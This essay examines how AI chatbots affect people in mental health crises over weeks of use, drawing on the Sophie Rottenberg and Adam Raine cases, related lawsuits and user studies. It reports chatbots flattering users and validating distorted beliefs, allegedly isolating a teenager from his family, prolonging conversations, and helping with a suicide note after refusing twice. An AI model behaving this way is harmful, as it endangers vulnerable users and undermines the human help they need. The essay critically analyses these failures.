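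OpenAI has since worked on this problem, partly through the safety summaries it introduced in May 2026. Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Improves ChatGPT to Recognize Harmful Intent Over Time* reports a 39% improvement in safe responses to suicide and self-harm cases in tests of GPT-5.5 Instant. Readers would need the starting rate to know how many unsafe replies remain.

Sycophancy can do harm even when every safeguard works. Suppose the bereaved woman writes again that her family would have an easier time without her. An assistant can truthfully answer that it is miserable to feel like a burden, which accepts her feeling and leaves open whether she is right. The next night she adds that her sister sounded exhausted, and the night after that an aunt forgot to ring. If each reply accepts her interpretation as well as her feeling, the assistant will soon treat it as a fact that she is a burden,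 without ever telling her that she should die.

Vecchione and colleagues cite a finding that training a model to be warm makes it more sycophantic, especially when users say they are vulnerable. This counts against the hope that a warmer assistant will be more attentive. They also cite evidence that people are worse at recognizing an AI's bias when it favours their own views, so the woman may be less likely than anyone else to notice it.

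Constant availability adds to the problem. A friend eventually has to go to bed, and she may ask whether anyone else knows. An assistant can keep replying indefinitely, and it often ends its reply with another question. One person interviewed by Vecchione and colleagues complained that the system "won't let you have the last word". Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told NPR that companies design general-purpose chatbots to keep people engaged for as long as possible. Some of this behavior may instead be a side effect of training, but it takes up just as much of the person's time.

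Clinicians recommend inviting a person in crisis to keep talking. This can be right for someone who is about to be alone with suicidal thoughts, but it can be wrong for someone who was about to go downstairs and talk to her mother.

Long use of an assistant also makes it easier to keep a secret from other people. Confiding in the assistant can relieve the discomfort that sometimes leads a person to tell someone else. A friend who hears a worrying secret may also tell a parent or a doctor, which an assistant usually can't do.

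### Sophie Rottenberg

Sophie Rottenberg, an American health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025, aged 29. Months later, her best friend found a record of conversations with ChatGPT on Rottenberg's laptop. Rottenberg's mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, shared nearly 1,800 pages of it with reporters for NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026).

Rottenberg had used ChatGPT mostly for everyday tasks, such as finding recipes, editing job applications and naming a puppy. She had also given it a prompt popular on Reddit that told it to act as a therapist called Harry. When she wrote that she was having suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT called her brave and gave her a six-step plan. It advised her to see a therapist, consider asking a doctor about medication, make a safety plan, list emergency contacts and call 988, though nobody knows whether she called.

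Reiley quotes more of the conversations in The New York Times' *What My Daughter Told ChatGPT Before She Took Her Life* (2025). Around early November 2024, Rottenberg wrote that she was planning to kill herself after Thanksgiving but didn't want to, because of what it would do to her family. ChatGPT urged her to reach out to someone immediately and asked how it could go on supporting her. That answer might have received a fair score on a test of single replies, since it expressed concern, encouraged her to seek help and kept the conversation open. But she also told ChatGPT that she was not being truthful with her therapist and didn't plan to tell anyone about her suicidal thoughts.

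Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention nonprofit, read the log for NPR. She thought ChatGPT had responded to Rottenberg's requests and not necessarily to her state of mind. A therapist who knew she was suicidal would have discussed those thoughts first. Whiteside also thought Rottenberg's refusal to tell anyone "warranted an exploration of why", and that ChatGPT neither recognized nor questioned the shame in her messages. Reiley adds that ChatGPT never assessed how likely her daughter was to attempt suicide. She suspects her daughter found the advice easy to ignore because so much of it came as bullet points.

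ChatGPT could not tell Rottenberg's parents, although she was living with them, or her therapist. It could find out whether she had followed its advice only by asking her. A human therapist who heard of such a plan might have encouraged her to go into hospital, or had her committed. Reiley thinks her daughter may have held back from her therapist because she feared this. If so, she confided in ChatGPT partly because it could not intervene.

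In December she told her parents she was suicidal, but she described the crisis as passing and told them not to worry. Reiley believes ChatGPT made it easier for her daughter to hide how serious it was. ChatGPT also helped with the note she left. According to NPR, it refused twice to write one and did so when she asked a third time, but Reiley writes that it improved a note at her daughter's request.

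According to *She turned to ChatGPT during a mental health crisis* (Chatterjee, 2026), Reiley doesn't believe that ChatGPT caused her daughter's death. She thinks that without it, her daughter would have shown more of her distress to other people and might still be alive. This is plausible, but Rottenberg might also have told no one. The mental health experts Chatterjee spoke to thought general-purpose chatbots had become much safer since then.

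### Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old high school student in California, died by suicide in the spring of 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August. According to Fortune's (2025) account of their complaint, he first used ChatGPT for homework and other ordinary tasks, then began to write about his mental health. They allege that when he disclosed suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT gave him dangerous information and often failed to offer crisis resources. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that they also accuse it of systematically isolating him from the people who loved him. The family accuses OpenAI of releasing the model he used, GPT-4o, despite concerns about flattery and safety.

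OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the teenager's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company told the court ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI also argues that he had told ChatGPT about recurring suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it. The company objects that the family quoted only excerpts, and it has given the court the full transcripts under seal, according to The Decoder. Outsiders therefore can't check either account against the whole conversation.

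Both sides cite numbers that are easy to misread. The family's complaint counts 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT. But a reply that recommends the Suicide and Crisis Lifeline also mentions suicide, so an unknown share of the 1,275 may be referrals. OpenAI's figure counts only referrals, so it leaves out what else ChatGPT told Adam.

The lawsuit is now part of a larger proceeding. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists it among the ChatGPT cases the court considered handling together. The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports 12 coordinated cases as of February 2026. By December 1 there were 33, all before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

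A central question in these cases is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would shield the company from the strict standards of product liability law. The families argue that design choices, such as putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety, are defects in a product. In a separate case against Character.AI, the court treated a chatbot as a product because the complaint concerned specific design features.

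### When the conversation undoes the referral

ChatGPT referred both of these people to human help. It urged Rottenberg to talk to someone while it continued to play a therapist she could talk to instead. If the Raines are right, it drew their son away from his family in the same conversation in which it gave him referrals. A company could count a hundred correct referrals in such a conversation, but the rest of the conversation can still give the person reasons to ignore them.

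In November, Rottenberg had told only ChatGPT about her plan. Supporters of immediate referral might conclude that it should have stopped responding, but that would not have alerted anyone else, and she could have opened a new chat. Reiley asks whether an assistant could require a user to complete a safety plan before it gives any further advice. That would be harder to skip than a bullet point, though someone who was misleading her therapist might fill in the plan untruthfully too.

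The cases are equally a problem for the view that assistants should stay in the conversation. Harry's replies were patient and kind and kept the conversation going, but after months Rottenberg's therapist still didn't know that she was suicidal. A developer that adopts this policy would need to check both the tone of each reply and whether long conversations tend to end with another person knowing about the danger.

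We can't tell from either case how often this happens, or whether the person would have lived without the assistant. So many people write to ChatGPT about suicide that some of them will die by suicide whatever it does. Journalists and courts hear about those deaths, but they rarely hear from people who stayed alive because of a conversation. People who read a log after a death know how it ended, which makes each missed opportunity look more obvious than it was. The cases can still prove that a particular failure is possible. A safeguard that blocks a request twice and allows it the third time is faulty, whether or not it changed what happened to Rottenberg.

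### Trials and interviews about weeks of use

Randomized trials can better separate the effects of chatbots from the troubles people bring to them. In 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published one in which people used ChatGPT over several weeks. Those who used it most tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it by the end. The researchers assigned the kind of conversation and whether it was by text or voice, but participants chose how long they talked, so heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have used it more. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, has run trials with models that varied in how much they encouraged a relationship with the user, and found that people could grow more attached to a model without becoming any better off.

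Vecchione and colleagues cite experiments on sycophancy. In one, sustained exposure to a sycophantic AI left people less satisfied with their real social lives and less inclined to ask close friends and family for advice. In another, sycophantic conversations made people overconfident and their attitudes more extreme, and the effects lasted at least a week. These results suggest that flattery causes some of the displacement of human relationships, and a developer could reduce flattery without making an assistant less available.

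Vecchione and colleagues studied 18 American adults for six months, all of whom already used an assistant at least once a week for their mental or emotional health. They interviewed all 18. Smaller groups kept a diary for four weeks, took part in focus groups or came back for a final interview.

Most of these users had started with work, study or planning and moved on to personal matters without deciding to. One noticed this only after wondering why a conversation with a chatbot had been so upsetting. They valued being able to write at any hour without feeling judged or wearing out their friends. Several had also lost access to therapy because it cost too much or because they had changed jobs or moved.

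Many of the same people described depending on the assistant. Diary sessions lasted from fifteen minutes to four hours, sometimes with the chat open in the background while the person cooked or worked. One woman said the assistant's continual questions "really made me spiral worse", and a later conversation with a human therapist resolved what the assistant had stirred up. Another thought the assistant encouraged her to analyze every small situation when she could have moved on much sooner.

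One man, who had stopped therapy partly because of the cost, described a romantic relationship with a persona he had built. He felt something like withdrawal when he cut back. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, the model behind the persona, he felt that the company had "lobotomized" her, because she began telling him they couldn't discuss certain things. A developer that makes a model safer may therefore hurt people who have grown attached to the old one.

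Much of the strongest evidence comes from this one man, so the study can't show how common such dependence is. The participants were all volunteers who were using assistants regularly when the study began, so it would have missed people who tried one for a week and stopped. Vecchione and colleagues blame commercial incentives for much of what they found, but interviews with users can't show why a company chose a design.

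### People with no other listener

An assistant can displace other people only if the user has people to turn to. Vecchione and colleagues found that for most participants, it filled gaps that others had left, such as the hours when a therapist was unavailable. One participant couldn't afford $200 for therapy, or even a reduced rate. Another said she had nobody to talk to and wished she did.

The Boston Globe (2025) tells a hopeful story of this kind. Lonnie DiNello, a 48-year-old woman in Connecticut, had been severely depressed for months and was grieving for her mother. One December evening she was still in bed, wanting to contact friends but afraid of overwhelming them. She had seen people online describe using ChatGPT as a journal, and the newspaper reports that her AI companions changed her life. Her story is also a single case and can't outweigh Rottenberg's, but counting only deaths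 would leave out cases like hers.

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) counts a person as harmed if she is worse off than she would have been without the AI or with a more responsibly designed one. A man with no therapist and no close friends may be better off with an assistant than without one. He may still have been harmed if it kept him up for four hours when a better one would have helped him find a support group. His lack of alternatives is a good reason to offer him an assistant, but the assistant should still be designed responsibly.

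People can also believe they have no one to talk to when they do. DiNello had friends, Rottenberg had parents in the next room, and the bereaved woman has a sister who rings every night. One person Vecchione and colleagues interviewed felt judged by anyone they talked to, even people who weren't judging them. An assistant can't tell from a first message whether someone has nobody or can't bear to ask, but it could find out over several weeks.

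### What an attentive helper would do over weeks

A helper who sees someone repeatedly has to be able to disagree. Reiley thinks that when a person feels she deserves to be erased, a good therapist would ask what she has done to merit such a harsh sentence. That question challenges the belief without dismissing the pain behind it. Several people in the interview study had written instructions telling their assistant not to flatter them, and one compared the effort of correcting it to pulling on a leash. Someone in acute distress is unlikely to write such instructions or correct the assistant, so it has to disagree without being told to.

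Garofalo and Vecchione (2025), in *All the Lonely People*, call the chatbot a "talking mirror" that can't surprise or challenge people beyond what their prompts allow. This seems to underestimate what developers can change, but it describes well what can happen to a user who sets the tone every night and hears it repeated back. Other people can interrupt this pattern by offering a second opinion, but only if the user tells them about the conversations. Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026), in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, studied Reddit discussions where people described their conversations with AI and other users sometimes challenged what the AI had told them.

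A helper would also notice patterns. Whiteside would ask a suicidal client when the thought first came that morning and what happened just before it. If the bereaved woman usually writes within an hour of her sister's call, an assistant with a record of earlier conversations could point this out and ask what happens on the phone. That record would also be a detailed account of her worst nights, and Vecchione and colleagues warn that conversations with chatbots lack the legal confidentiality of clinical care.

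To involve other people, an assistant needs to do more than keep reminding the user that they exist. Whiteside would have told Rottenberg that many people in her position had found someone to trust after thinking it impossible, and would have helped her work out how to tell her therapist or parents. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, wants trained crisis counsellors to be able to join the chat. She considers ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature a small step in the right direction. A user can avoid it by switching accounts, and might become more distressed if a friend declines the invitation. OpenAI told NPR that adoption had been good but gave no numbers.

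Finally, a helper has to let people leave. Vecchione and colleagues point out that the gaps between therapy sessions give patients time to practise coping without the therapist. Knox and colleagues worry that relationships with AI companions have no natural end, and they describe Replika users who felt guilty about abandoning their companions. They take one idea for an ending from Tamagotchis, the digital pets of the 1990s, some of which grew up and left with a partner instead of dying. Nobody has tested whether a happy farewell would make it easier to leave a chatbot, and an assistant that claimed to be leaving for a life of its own would be adding another pretence.

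An ordinary good night would often be enough. If the bereaved woman is not in danger and writes that she is going to text her sister, the assistant can wish her well without asking another question. When she next writes, it can ask what her sister said.
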